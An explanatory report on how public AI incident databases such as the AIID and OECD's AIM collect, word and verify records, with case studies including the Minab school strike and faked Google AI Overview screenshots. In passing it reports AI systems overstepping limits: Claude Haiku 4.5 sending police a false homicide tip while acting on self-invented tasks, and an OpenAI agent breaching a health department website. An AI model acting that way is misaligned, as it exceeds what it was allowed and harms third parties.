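# Keeping Trustworthy Public Records of AI Incidents

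## What AI incident databases hold and how a report becomes a record

An AI incident database is a public collection of events in which an AI system allegedly played a part in harm or near harm. Entries may cover a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance, a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping call, or a court brief that cites nonexistent cases. Researchers, policy analysts and engineers use these databases to learn what has gone wrong and, they hope, to avoid repeating it. The idea comes from transport, where authorities have long kept crash records for the same purpose.

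### The main collections

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, which exists to advance it. Sean McGregor, the machine learning researcher who launched the database, is its executive director, and Daniel Atherton is its lead editor. The site lists only these two as incident editors, who decide what happens to submissions.

Anyone can submit a report. By spring 2026 the AIID had received 5,866 submissions from 123 named contributors and an unknown number of anonymous ones, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), which McGregor co-wrote. Most were news articles, but some were academic papers, legal filings or social media posts. The site's leaderboard credits Atherton alone with 3,336 reports, about 57% of that total. (The paper and the leaderboard both list 934 anonymous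 submissions, so their totals probably date from around the same time.) A very small group therefore finds much of the material and also rules on it.

Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the numbering had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026, after 148 additions in three months. At that pace, it would reach about 1,800 by early December. Scams and impersonation made up the largest group of additions, with 27 records, followed by political influence operations with 25 and errors in legal and other formal documents with 19. Atherton warns against reading these figures as rates of harm. For instance, the additions include a cluster from Kosovo because fake election videos there led Atherton to collect older cases from the local press.

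The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy market economies, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), whose first phase began in 2023. AIM is far larger and largely automatic. Its live page showed about 18,935 entries in mid-November 2026, and in early December the OECD put the total at about 19,565. The total includes both incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could. In the spring, Mengesha and colleagues found that 5,312 of 14,530 entries were hazards.

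The third collection is the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). People curate its entries, as they do at the AIID. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a framework for assessing AI risk, uses AIAAIC data rather than AIM's because it found that automated labelling of news text was inconsistent about who suffered the harm.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison of the three collections. The researchers pooled them in September 2026, merged the duplicates and screened AIM's entries for harm that had actually occurred. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, with 2,872 from the AIID and AIAAIC together and 6,129 from AIM. The AIID held more than 1,600 records by then, so at least a thousand or so must have come from AIAAIC alone. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and AIM draw on much the same news sources,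 so an event listed in two databases does not necessarily have two independent sources.

### One submission through the AIID

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026; current edition Version 2, October 1, 2026) describes how a submission becomes a record. The guide depends on the distinction between a report and an incident record. A report is a single source document, such as an article, a court filing or a post. An incident record, which the guide calls an "incident ID", is the database's numbered summary of one event, with one or more reports attached.

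Incident 1558, for example, concerns an emergency bankruptcy motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in April 2026. According to the record, the motion contained AI-generated legal errors. Suppose the AIID first learns of the incident from a newspaper article that a reader sends in.

The submitter enters the article as a report before anyone settles on a summary, recording its web address, title, byline, publication date, download date and full text. Editors remove advertisements and menus but must not change the story's wording, since the stored copy may one day be the only one left.

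To treat an article as describing an incident, Atherton and McGregor want a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. They test causation by asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Legal errors count as incidents once they reach a court. An invented citation in a filed motion counts because it burdens the court and the other parties, while one that a lawyer catches in a private draft is only a product error.

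A similar distinction applies to near misses, which usually qualify only if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, an event qualifies if a bank employee stops a victim of voice cloning from sending money, but usually not if a robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

The evidence test requires only one source to support the essential event.

Next the editor searches the existing records by the names of the parties, the case, the system and the place, and by distinctive phrases from the article. What happens then depends on what the article turns out to cover:

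- An event that already has a record. The article joins that record as a further report. So do later lawsuits, fines and apologies over the same event. A regulator's notice about the robotaxi that blocked an ambulance belongs with the original obstruction.
- A separate event with the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm. The editor can class it as a variant of the known incident. All of those features should match, so if nobody knows which tool a law firm used, a looser "related incident" link is safer.
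- A new event. The editor creates a new record.
- A danger without an event, as when researchers show that a class of models is open to an attack that nobody has yet carried out. The AIID calls this an issue and keeps it apart from incidents.

Some stories are not included in the collection. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a company whose AI program exposes employee data through ordinary lapses in access control. Although the program's purpose is AI, AI did not cause the leak.

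If the submitted incident is new, the editor chooses a baseline report, the source that will establish the record. It need not be the earliest report. Atherton and McGregor rank primary public documents first, such as court filings, recall notices and company disclosures, followed by independent reporting with clear sourcing, then specialist or local outlets with facts found nowhere else. A firsthand social media post comes last, for cases where no other direct evidence exists and the editor can preserve or corroborate it. Among sources of similar quality, they prefer the earliest one without a paywall. This preference can conflict with their advice to avoid rewrites, because the newsroom that broke a story often charges for access and the free versions are often rewrites.

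Once the editor has a source, they write the record. Its date should be the date of the harm, here April 9, when the firm filed the motion. Editors use the article's publication date only as a last resort. The title is short and in the past tense. The description covers what happened, how AI was involved and who was harmed, in about 500 characters. Both should identify allegations as allegations. Separate fields name the system, its developer, its deployer and the harmed parties. Editors may not guess the developer from a law firm's client list or from which chatbot is most popular. Before publishing, they check the title and description against the baseline report.

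The record stays open after that. A judge's order or the firm's apology would be added to it as a new report or a response, and the editor would rewrite the description only if the new material changed the essential event, the harm or the part AI played. Editors may add a dated note about a later development, but they don't have to, so the absence of a note doesn't mean that nothing has happened since.

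### How AIM does it

AIM automates nearly all of this work. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the process starts with Event Registry, a news platform that collects more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into clusters called "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI.

A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that look irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article, and the most common label becomes the event's label. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and details of the harm from three articles, which the software picks by outlet rank. Finally, the system compares the summary with the ten most similar ones already in AIM, and o3-mini either merges the event into one of those entries or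 opens a new one. Articles can join an entry for four days, and later coverage is likely to become a separate event.

The OECD gives two figures for the number of entries AIM adds per day, around 10 and around 30. The live totals fit the higher figure, since AIM grew by about 630 entries between November 10 and December 2. The method has also changed since the OECD described it, as entries from November 2026 refer to extra categories such as "beneficial use" and "complementary information".

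Two features of this design affect how far a reader can rely on an entry. The label depends on a vote across the articles, and the OECD mentions no discount for copies, so three reprints of one wire story would apparently count as three votes. The models write the summary when the entry first goes up, and the OECD's description includes no obvious way to update it if a newspaper prints a correction a week later.

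Each AIM entry includes a machine-written reason for its label, which is more than most databases offer. These reasons make it easy to see where AIM and the AIID differ. On November 10, 2026, AIM listed a forecast that Germany may lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years and labelled it a hazard. Atherton and McGregor would leave a forecast out by default. A day earlier, AIM had labelled a breach of account data at Anthropic's Claude service an incident. The breach came through a flaw in third-party software and looks a lot like the leak that falls outside the AIID's scope.

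The reasons can also reveal obvious mistakes. One entry from November 9 is about a warning from the police commissioner of Hyderabad. Its summary describes hackers using AI agents to commit "significant financial fraud", but the explanation below it says the entry is labeled a hazard because no actual harm has occurred. A human editor comparing the two would probably have caught the contradiction.

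It is hard to know how often the models are wrong. For the classifier that AIM used before November 2024, OECD's *Event Registry data* reports a precision of 89% and a recall of 90%, so about one in ten of its detections was false and it missed about one in ten real incidents. Those scores come from a test set in which nearly three quarters of the examples were real incidents, a much higher share than in the daily news. Scores for sorting incidents by type of harm were lower, at 57% on both measures. The OECD gives no such scores in its account of the newer language models.

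At the AIID, a person compares the record with its source and considers how close the source was to the event and whether it has a stake in the story, but does not reinvestigate the event. At AIM, a model classifies coverage by whether it fits the OECD's definitions, and the OECD's account of the process includes no step at which a person reads an entry before it appears. The OECD says it "does not independently verify" the accuracy of the third-party information in AIM.

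### Why the record rests on open sources

All of this would matter less if companies had to report their AI incidents publicly. Aviation and medicine have had systematic incident monitoring for years. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries for features that a US scheme for AI could adopt. So far, lawmakers have passed only narrow AI reporting schemes, which don't require reports to be made public.

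Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported to national authorities. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues, writing in May 2026, point out that neither body has a mandate to pool or publish these reports, and that the definition of "serious" leaves out many harms most people would call serious. Allmendinger and colleagues also noted in November that Article 73 reports go to the authorities, not to the public.

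The American state laws are even narrower. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to only a handful of frontier developers and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. They would not normally cover a deepfake scam or a wrongful arrest after a false face match. Neither law requires public disclosure, and New York's does not take effect until January 2027.

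As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI incident reporting. Australia may introduce it. After an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June, the country's prime minister announced a regulator that will require rapid incident reports, according to an AIM entry of November 10. The entry is a machine-written summary of press coverage, so it warrants the same caution as any other AIM entry.

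Companies rarely report AI incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, where they must disclose risks that matter to investors. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

The remaining material is public: news stories, court papers, regulators' notices, and posts by people who were there. According to the OECD's *AI Incidents* page, AIM starts from the press because many incidents never become public by another route. Investigators call collecting and checking such material open-source intelligence, or OSINT. Here "open" means that anyone can inspect the material, though it may be false or may later disappear.

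### How the evidence can fail

A record of this kind stands on documents that other people wrote and still control, and it can go wrong in three main ways.

A report may describe a hoax incident, an invented event in which an AI system supposedly caused harm. Hoax incidents are easy to confuse with real deceptions that people carried out with AI, such as Incident 1479 in the AIID. In that case, someone used a ChatGPT-generated picture of a nonexistent homeless man to support false reports of burglary and sexual battery in St. Petersburg, Florida. The reported crimes were invented, but someone did make the false reports and use the AI image. It would be a hoax incident only if the story of the false reports were made up. A database that accepts one adequate source has to be good at telling the two apart, because that source could be a convincing fake article or screenshot.

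A source may also be corrected or retracted. A newspaper that issues a correction may fix one detail and stand by the rest of its story. In a retraction, the publisher or author declares that nobody should rely on the piece any longer. Either can come long after the record was published, and the editor who wrote the record may not hear of it.

Sources also disappear. Incident 1512 concerns an opinion article that *The Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Age* took down after its author used Microsoft's Copilot without disclosing it, so the newspapers have removed the main piece of evidence. The reason is known in this case, but most readers who follow a dead link can't tell whether the publisher lost faith in the story or just redesigned its website.

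## Recording an allegation without vouching for it

An incident record can remain accurate after its source is discredited if it attributes the claim to that source. Suppose a newspaper reports that a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, and the story turns out to be false. A database that recorded the advice as fact was wrong, but one that recorded it as the newspaper's allegation was accurate, though perhaps not very useful.

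Atherton and McGregor want the AIID to be the second kind of database. Their governing principle is that it records "publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm" and doesn't adjudicate every factual claim. An incident title therefore summarizes what the sources support and is "not a finding of legal liability or technical causation". Under the same principle, editors must state clearly what the sources do establish, so they can't hedge everything.

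### Four claims in one record

A record of the robotaxi that blocked an ambulance could contain four separate claims:

1. The event happened: the car stopped in the ambulance's path.
2. AI was involved: the automated driving system was in control at the time, and not a remote operator.
3. Harm followed: the patient reached hospital late and got worse.
4. AI helped cause the harm: without the driving system, the patient would probably have done better.

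Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. A bystander's video could settle whether the car stopped, but it may take the company's logs to show what was driving it. Proving the harm requires medical records, and proving the causal claim requires a judgment about what would have happened otherwise. The causal claim usually has the weakest evidence, but it is what makes this an AI incident instead of an ordinary traffic problem.

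Placing "reportedly" or "allegedly" next to the uncertain claim, rather than at the front of a title, can show readers which claim is in doubt. The title of AIID Incident 434 begins "Sudden Braking by Tesla Allegedly on Self-Driving Mode", so "allegedly" applies only to whether the software was driving. The rest of the title states as fact that the braking caused a pileup.

### The inclusion test and the but-for test

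The AIID's five inclusion questions cover these four claims and add a check on the evidence. Each question allows some flexibility. The exact model can be unknown, as long as the source establishes that some AI capability was involved. The harm can be modest but must exceed ordinary inconvenience. One source is enough if the editor can express any uncertainty "without turning the record into speculation".

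The guide's one-page summary is stricter than the five questions. In it, Atherton and McGregor want at least one source that clearly supports the date, system, mechanism and harm. An editor following the summary could therefore reject a story that would pass the five questions.

A system is "implicated" if the harm would probably not have occurred "in substantially the same way" without its actions, outputs, omissions or delegated authority. Lawyers call this kind of causal test a but-for test. The system need not be the only cause or the main one. It also need not have malfunctioned, so a voice-cloning tool that works perfectly can be implicated in a scam.

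But-for tests have a well-known weakness when an outcome has two sufficient causes. If a biased algorithm and a biased manager would each have rejected a job applicant, removing either one would not change the outcome, so neither passes the test. The phrase "in substantially the same way" gives editors some discretion, since a rejection by a manager might count as a different way.

In practice, an editor with two newspaper articles usually can't know what would have happened without the AI. The test makes most sense if the editor assumes the source is right and asks whether the harm would have happened anyway. This reading fits the governing principle, but a pass then means only that the AI would be a cause if the allegation were true.

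### How the wording changes with the source

Once a story is in, the wording depends on who has established what. Suppose policyholders sue a health insurer, claiming that its algorithm turned down valid claims. Atherton and McGregor's rules would work out roughly like this:

| What the sources contain | What the editor should do | A title that fits |
|---|---|---|
| An allegation or a pending lawsuit | Use "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" | Insurer's Algorithm Allegedly Denied Valid Claims |
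| An admission that the algorithm denied the claims, but not that they were valid | State the admitted event directly and stay cautious about the rest | Insurer's Algorithm Denied Claims That Were Allegedly Valid |
| A formal finding by a court or regulator | State the finding directly, naming the body if useful | State Regulator Found That Insurer's Algorithm Unlawfully Denied Claims |
| A settlement without admission | Keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged | The same title as for the lawsuit |
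| A dispute over whether a video is authentic or AI-generated | Attribute the judgment to whoever made it | "Video Reportedly Identified as AI-Generated" (the guide's own example) |

These rules depend more on the speaker's status than on the quality of the evidence. A tip from one anonymous source and a six-month investigation with documents would both get "reportedly", which is one reason to grade the evidence as well. An official finding is stated as fact, even though some official bodies investigate themselves. The rules also don't cover leaks about unpublished official findings.

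### Known, potential and unknowable

Researchers can also express doubt in the labels they attach to a record. The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy describes what an AI system was for, what technology it used and what technically went wrong. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for people who have only public reports. They expect outsiders to almost always know the goal, often know the methods and rarely know the exact cause of failure.

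Annotators therefore mark each GMF label "known" or "potential" to show how firmly they can assign it, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes. For the Tesla in the tunnel, an annotator might mark automated driving as a known goal and a misread camera image as a potential cause. Annotators also save the relevant passage from the report and their reasoning, so that another expert can later upgrade or downgrade the label.

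The markers are a good idea, but they cover only technical facts about the system, not whether the event happened or anyone was harmed. The taxonomy also fits poorly when nothing failed technically, as with most deepfakes. When Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) wrote *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, only 188 of the database's 750 or so incidents had GMF labels.

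Paeth and colleagues also argue that no reform could remove all the uncertainty. Some facts are unavailable to outsiders because the developer or deployer keeps them private, and mandatory reporting could help with those. Other facts are unavailable to everyone, for example because the system didn't keep adequate logs or someone destroyed them. Causation can also be impossible to establish, because "the harm would not have occurred without the AI" is a claim about events that never took place. They conclude that people who run databases should build uncertainty into their methods instead of letting it deter them, and they point out that aviation and cybersecurity reporting went ahead despite similar gaps.

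Certainty about causes is out of reach, but this doesn't put all causal claims equally in doubt. Crash investigators routinely use flight recorders and simulators to answer counterfactual questions, and the AI Incident Database's test requires only a judgment about what would "probably" have happened. An investigator who has a software system's original inputs can sometimes run it again. The obstacle is often that whoever holds the inputs won't share them.

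### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. In a *Newsweek* analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children. Other counts range from about 150 to 180.

The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the data company Palantir. According to Air Force Times, Maven combines satellite images, drone feeds, radar and signals data, then classifies targets and recommends weapons. O'Connor reports that it helped the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

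The strike and the deaths of many children in it are well established. Associated Press (2026) reconstructed the strike from video footage, human rights reports and interviews, among other sources. Responsibility is a little less settled, at least officially. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials who said that a military inquiry had preliminarily found the US responsible. President Trump was still casting doubt on this in June, according to South China Morning Post's *Trump casts doubt on US striking Iran school on war's first day* (2026). O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November.

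There is good evidence that AI was involved in the campaign as a whole, but less evidence that it was involved in choosing this target. According to The New York Times (2026), investigators examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. The *Times* added that Anthropic's model Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Bloomberg has since reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

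Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doesn't know what role Claude played. Amodei also said that the use didn't violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes that a human made the final call in Minab. Neither point settles causation, because a person can approve a bad recommendation they would never have thought of themselves.

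The reports give different causes for the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. In this account, the warnings appeared in the Pentagon's target-development platform, and people overrode them. O'Connor lists over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, and all three could be true. Despite its headline about betrayal by AI, O'Connor's article also cites former officials who say the AI systems largely did what they were programmed to do.

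The result of the but-for test depends on which factor one removes. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of the *Times* report, explains that intelligence officers are supposed to check older targeting data against newer imagery or other data. Without Maven, but with the same old data and skipped check, US forces might well have hit the school anyway. Militaries have made comparable errors without AI, as when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people.

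But if the pace would have been slower than 1,000 targets a day without Maven, analysts might have had time to notice the school. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators get an "exceedingly small" window to review each target. Atherton and McGregor don't say which comparison an editor should make.

Minab passes the five questions as an allegation, mainly because of the Bloomberg report. It is borderline under the stricter summary because the public sources don't agree on a mechanism. Including it still seems right, provided the wording makes the doubt clear.

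The AI Incident Database did include the strike, as *Incident 1492*, under a title that refers to a "Purportedly AI-Enabled Targeting System" that "Was Reportedly Implicated" in a deadly US strike. "Purportedly" is an odd hedge, because there is little dispute that Maven uses AI. The title doesn't separately hedge US responsibility, which the government hasn't formally accepted, though the description uses "reportedly" for the claim that US forces struck the school. The description accurately places Maven in the campaign's targeting workflow, but it doesn't connect Maven to the choice of this school, which is the connection the inclusion test concerns.

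With the reporting available by late November, the rules would permit something like this:

> Title: Palantir's Maven AI System Reportedly Recommended Iranian Primary School as Target Before Deadly Missile Strike
>
> Description: On February 28, 2026, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 150 people, most of them children. A preliminary U.S. inquiry reportedly found U.S. forces responsible. They were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which reportedly recommended the school as a target. Reports also cite outdated intelligence and ignored warnings. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

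This version states the deaths as fact and hedges US responsibility and Maven's recommendation. It doesn't say that AI caused the strike. The editor's note would mention Claude and explain that reports describe it as part of Maven, but that its role in this strike is not publicly known. The editor should also attach Bloomberg's own article, because EconoTimes is a secondhand source for the key claim and illustrated its story with an AI-generated picture of the ruined school.

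AIM has at least four entries on the strike, and their accounts differ a good deal. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated March 13, says Maven's recommendations "contributed to a mistaken attack". The summary in OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), dated five days later, says an AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused "a fatal targeting error". The word "reportedly" hedges which AI system was involved, but not the claim that it caused the error.

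That second entry is also labelled a hazard, on the grounds that no harm has occurred. This may be because only one of the six articles beneath it is classified as being about the deaths, while most of the others concern Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. By June, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) described Claude as only "reportedly involved" and was labelled an incident. The wording seems to have depended on which articles the software grouped together.

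### Should a database record first and judge later?

The case for recording Minab before anyone has settled AI's role rests on five premises:

1. Official findings about AI incidents often come late or never. Nine months after Minab, the public had none from the Pentagon.
2. Public evidence decays in the meantime, as publishers change or remove articles.
3. A statement that someone made an allegation can be accurate even if the allegation is false.
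4. Uncertain reports are worth collecting, because many of them together can reveal a pattern that no single one proves.
5. Readers will treat an allegation as an allegation if the record labels it as one.

If all five hold, editors should record the event now, with its doubts attached, and revise the record as evidence comes in.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third is true, but most people consult an incident database to learn what AI systems did, and care less about what newspapers alleged. The fourth holds only if the reports are reasonably independent. The fifth is the weakest, because people tend to drop qualifiers when they repeat a claim.

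In September, Erfan (2026) headlined a newsletter post about the Minab strike *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The post cites a Bloomberg investigation, which cited anonymous officials involved in an unreleased review. Those officials blamed overreliance on AI, but also flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staffing cuts. The headline left out the anonymous officials, the fact that the review was unreleased, and every cause except AI.

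The database entry for Incident 1492 carries machine-assigned labels from a risk taxonomy developed at MIT. The labels give "AI" as the main cause and file the event under lack of capability or robustness, with nothing to mark doubt. The cause field is meant to record only which cause is "presented" as the main one. But a researcher who downloads a table of these labels may not see the entry's carefully worded title, and would then count Minab as a case of AI failure.

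Blaming careless readers, or arguing that the unqualified version would circulate anyway, is fair for a strike that newspapers covered around the world, but less so for an obscure case where the database entry is the first search result. A better remedy would be to give each of the four claims its own field and marker, so that exporting the data preserves the doubt.

The other common objection is that a listing damages reputations whatever its wording. Incident 1492 puts "Alleged" before the names of Palantir and Anthropic. The AI Incident Database's *Palantir* page lists the same event under "Incidents involved as Developer", a heading that omits the qualifier. Atherton and McGregor warn that a high count on such a page doesn't measure culpability, but a customer or investor could easily think it does.

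A database entry probably does Palantir little damage compared with the press coverage. A small company or a single lawyer has more to lose. The word "allegedly" may not protect the database either, because under English defamation law, a person who repeats someone else's allegation generally has to defend it as if it were their own.

A listing can also be unfair by drawing attention away from people. One of the two articles attached to Incident 1492 in August, from *The Guardian*, has a headline that begins "AI got the blame" and goes on to call the truth far more worrying. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. Filing Minab as an AI incident makes it easier to find, but it also suggests that AI was at fault before anyone has shown that it was.

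Even so, waiting is not the better policy for Minab. The main party in a position to judge the allegation is the military that reportedly carried out the strike, and if a database's editors had waited for the military's findings, they would still have no entry.

### What medicine does with unproven reports

For decades, drug regulators have recorded suspected side effects before judging whether the drug caused them. The UK set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Patients and health professionals can report a side effect on suspicion alone. In the US, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which two federal health agencies have run since 1990, accepts reports from anyone on the same basis.

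This openness also lets in false reports. James Laidler, an American doctor, tested VAERS in the early 2000s by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. By Laidler's account, the system accepted the report, and a VAERS representative later asked for his permission to delete it, which he gave. Because the entry is gone, the evidence for the story is now mainly his account.

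Recording unproven reports helped officials detect a vaccine side effect in 1999. VAERS had received about 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants after a new rotavirus vaccine. No single report proved that the vaccine was the cause, but together they led officials to recommend suspending it within a year of its approval. Further studies confirmed the link, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine.

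People have also dropped qualifiers on a large scale in medicine. VAERS data come with a warning that a report doesn't show that a vaccine caused anything. During the COVID-19 pandemic, campaigners still quoted the number of deaths reported to VAERS as the number of people the vaccines had killed.

The AIID is better protected than VAERS against made-up reports like the Hulk one, because most of its reports have already passed through a newsroom or a court, but it is less able to investigate the reports it accepts. When VAERS reports suggest a problem, officials can request medical records and compare vaccinated people with unvaccinated ones. The AIID has no power to demand Maven's logs, and it has no count of the strikes in which Maven's recommendations were sound. If the Pentagon publishes its findings, Incident 1492 will change only after someone brings them to the AIID and one of its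 two incident editors acts on them.

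## Checking whether screenshots, transcripts and documents are authentic

An item is authentic if it is what it is presented as, whether or not its contents are true. In May 2024, Google's AI generated the false answer that no African country has a name starting with K, although Kenya does. A screenshot of that answer is still authentic. Conversely, a forged company memo can accurately describe something the company does.

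An authentic item can also mislead. The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024) describes answers people shared that same month in which Google's AI suggested in bold type that they clean their washing machines with "chlorine bleach and white vinegar". Mixing the two can produce chlorine gas. The smaller type contained instructions to use one and then the other. A screenshot cropped to the bold line would have been authentic but would have made the advice look worse than it was.

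### Hoaxes made with AI and hoaxes about AI

Like the false crime reports in St. Petersburg, the story of Eric Langford was a real deception that relied on AI. In December 2025, millions of people came across the story of this Boy Scout, who supposedly vanished in New York's Adirondack Mountains in 1989 and reappeared in 2001. The AI Incident Database (AIID) record for Incident 1330, *Purportedly AI-Generated 'Eric Langford' Missing Boy Scout Hoax*, traces its spread from a YouTube channel called UNKNOWN Files to TikTok videos and AI-written blog posts. Because Langford never existed, the AIID recorded the deception as the incident.

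A fake error message went viral in June 2024 after an X account posted it. It appeared to show that a Russian troll had run out of ChatGPT credits while arguing for Donald Trump. OpenAI's *Fake Russian “troll” error message* (2024) concludes that OpenAI's models did not produce the message and that someone apparently wrote it by hand. The message contained invalid computer code and the wrong name for the model. An incident record based on the post alone would have reported a hoax as a real incident.

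The famous evidence that the account used AI was fake, but OpenAI found that the same person had used its models to write some of the account's posts. These were quarrelsome replies to strangers on subjects from motorcycles to whether the world is flat.

How strange a story sounds is a poor guide to whether it is authentic. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, a story many editors would have taken for a prank. According to Anthropic, the model was making up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out.

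Fakes can also make a real event look like a hoax. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released part of the source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. An image resembling a Claude blog post then circulated on X, presenting the leak as an April Fools' prank. Lead Stories' *Leak of Anthropic's "Claude Code" Source Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic, when asked, confirmed the leak was real and blamed human error. The company's confirmation is good evidence because a prank would have been less embarrassing.

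### Google's AI Overviews

The hardest cases mix real and fake material. In May 2024, Google released AI Overviews, which place an AI-written summary above the search results, to everyone in the US. Within days, users were posting screenshots of bad answers. The summaries had included advice to put glue in pizza sauce, apparently because of an 11-year-old Reddit joke, and to eat a rock a day, which came from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*.

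Some users competed to find the most outlandish answer, and a few made theirs up. One screenshot appeared to show Google citing a Reddit user who suggested jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge as a remedy for depression. The New York Times reported this as a claimed search result, then published a correction on May 24. The correction relies on a Google spokeswoman, who said the result was fake and had never appeared. The corrected article also calls the screenshot "manipulated" without attributing that judgment to anyone, and it doesn't mention any check by the newspaper itself.

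The AIID covers the episode as Incident 693, *Google AI Reportedly Delivering Confidently Incorrect and Harmful Information*, which has seven reports. Only the *Times* article mentions the Golden Gate answer, and the stored copy is the corrected version, with the notice at the end. Five of the others contain neither the false example nor the correction. The remaining report covers a mistake in a video search demonstration on the day Google announced the feature, before the screenshots spread.

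The reports differ in how well they support the answers they do describe:

- The Verge's *Google promised a better search experience* (2024) states that Google was still giving the glue advice at the time of writing.
- Business Insider's *Google's AI search feature suggested using glue to keep cheese sticking* (2024) relies on a screenshot from X for the glue answer and says only that Google "appeared to" give it. But a reporter there also ran a query about the Tower of London and got an answer that confused it with Big Ben.
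- Futurism's *Google’s AI Is Churning Out a Deluge* (2024) draws mostly on screenshots from X. For the false claim that Barack Obama was the first Muslim president, it at least names the journalist who received the answer, Sarah Scire of Nieman Lab.
- The Washington Post's *Why Google’s AI might recommend you mix glue into your pizza* (2024) confirmed that Google's AI had called Obama a Muslim. Google told the newspaper that it had removed the false information.
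- The New York Times' *Google Rolls Back A.I. Search Feature After Flubs and Flaws* (2024) repeats the glue and rock answers, but its own tests concern how often the overviews still appeared.

The AIID's summary of Incident 693 is accurate, and its examples, the glue and Obama answers, are among the best supported. But it doesn't mention that fakes were circulating, so a reader who remembers the Golden Gate screenshot could reasonably assume that the incident covers it. A sentence about the fakes in the editor's notes would prevent that.

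### Could anyone have checked Google's denial?

In a blog post at the end of May, Google wrote that people had shared "a very large number of faked screenshots". It said that dangerous answers about depression, smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars had never appeared. It didn't say how many fakes it had found or how it had determined that those answers never appeared.

Google had an obvious business reason to deny that its search engine had recommended suicide, which would be much more damaging than recommending glue. But it admitted to the glue and rock answers in the same post, which makes its denial of the others more credible than a blanket denial would have been. The Golden Gate screenshot was probably fake, but an editor should still attribute that conclusion to Google, because nobody else seems to have tested it publicly.

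Google encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to run the search themselves. This was a weak test by then, because the company had already made more than a dozen technical changes. The day after the post, The New York Times tried six queries that Google had used to promote the feature, and only one still consistently produced an overview. The absence of the Golden Gate answer was therefore little evidence that the screenshot was fake.

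Better tests were available at the time. A reporter could have asked the poster for the original image and browser history, and searched for the Reddit comment, since the real glue answer was traced to a real comment. Failing to find it would have been a reason for suspicion, though finding it would not have proved that Google quoted it. Several people in different places could also have run the query on the day the screenshot appeared, before Google changed the system.

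The best test was to search any records Google had kept of past answers for the bridge answer. The company reported that overviews had violated its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, so it had some way of reviewing past answers. It could have let an outside auditor do the search and publish the method.

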